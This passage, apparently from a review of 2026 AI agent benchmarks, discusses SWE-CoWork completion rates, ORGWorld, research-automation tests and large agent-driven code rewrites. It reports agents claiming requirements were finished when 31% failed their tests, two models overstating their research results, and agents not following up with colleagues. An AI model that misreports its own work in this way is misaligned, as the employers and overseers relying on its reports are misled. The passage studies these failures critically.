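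Strict marking alone could produce the gap between 63% and 8%. If an assignment had six independent parts and a model got each right 63% of the time, it would get all six right on about 6% of assignments (0.63⁶). Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports a similar gap in a test of payment software by the company Stripe, where the average score was 78.1% but only 29.4% of runs passed every check.

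In another experiment by Xuan, GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start and passed roughly 79% of the tests, about 16 points more than when it did not. The number of completed assignments did not change, although the same increase would raise completion from 6% to 24% in the example with six parts. The additional passes must have come in assignments where something else still failed, so most assignments evidently contain at least one requirement that the model could not meet even when it knew about it.

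Agents also failed to keep track of their work. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents often didn't ask again. Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests. An employer would probably mind these wrong reports more than an honest report of unfinished work, and a benchmark that grades only the final code can't detect them.

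A simulated company still differs from a real one, and its difficulty depends on its design. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays of general office work with 15 colleagues. It is also strict, since a day counts only if the agent completes every duty and does nothing forbidden. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The work and the leading models differ from those in SWE-CoWork, but the two benchmarks give very different impressions of how close agents are to doing an office job.

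### Research and very large projects

Part of a researcher's job is deciding what to try. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which models had to invent a way of training AI as good as one that people had recently found. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models came closer but still fell short, and they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

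In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents managed all of the engineering, which is what agentic coding benchmarks test, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

Agents do much better at research when the goal is fixed. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. It uses the code of 48 computer-science papers, with each paper's main contribution deleted. The agent has five hours and no internet access to write a replacement that outperforms the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22. With so few tasks, the difference could be chance, but both results are impressive because the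 agents had to beat published work. Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, these agents started with the rest of a working program and a definite measure of success.

The largest projects that agents completed in 2026 also had a clear target. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, from July, describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust in 11 days. The original code was about 535,000 lines long. In November, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reported that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the work with AI agents and some help from a team, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

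A completion rate of 8% on SWE-CoWork gave little reason to expect these projects to succeed. The old program probably explains much of the difference, because it settles most questions about what the new one should do, and developers can run both and compare the results. Supervision matters too, since an engineer can notice when an agent wrongly reports that a part is finished. People also choose projects they expect agents to complete, and they are more likely to write about the ones that succeed. To learn which benchmark best predicts success on such projects, researchers would need to give several models the same projects and count the failures as well.
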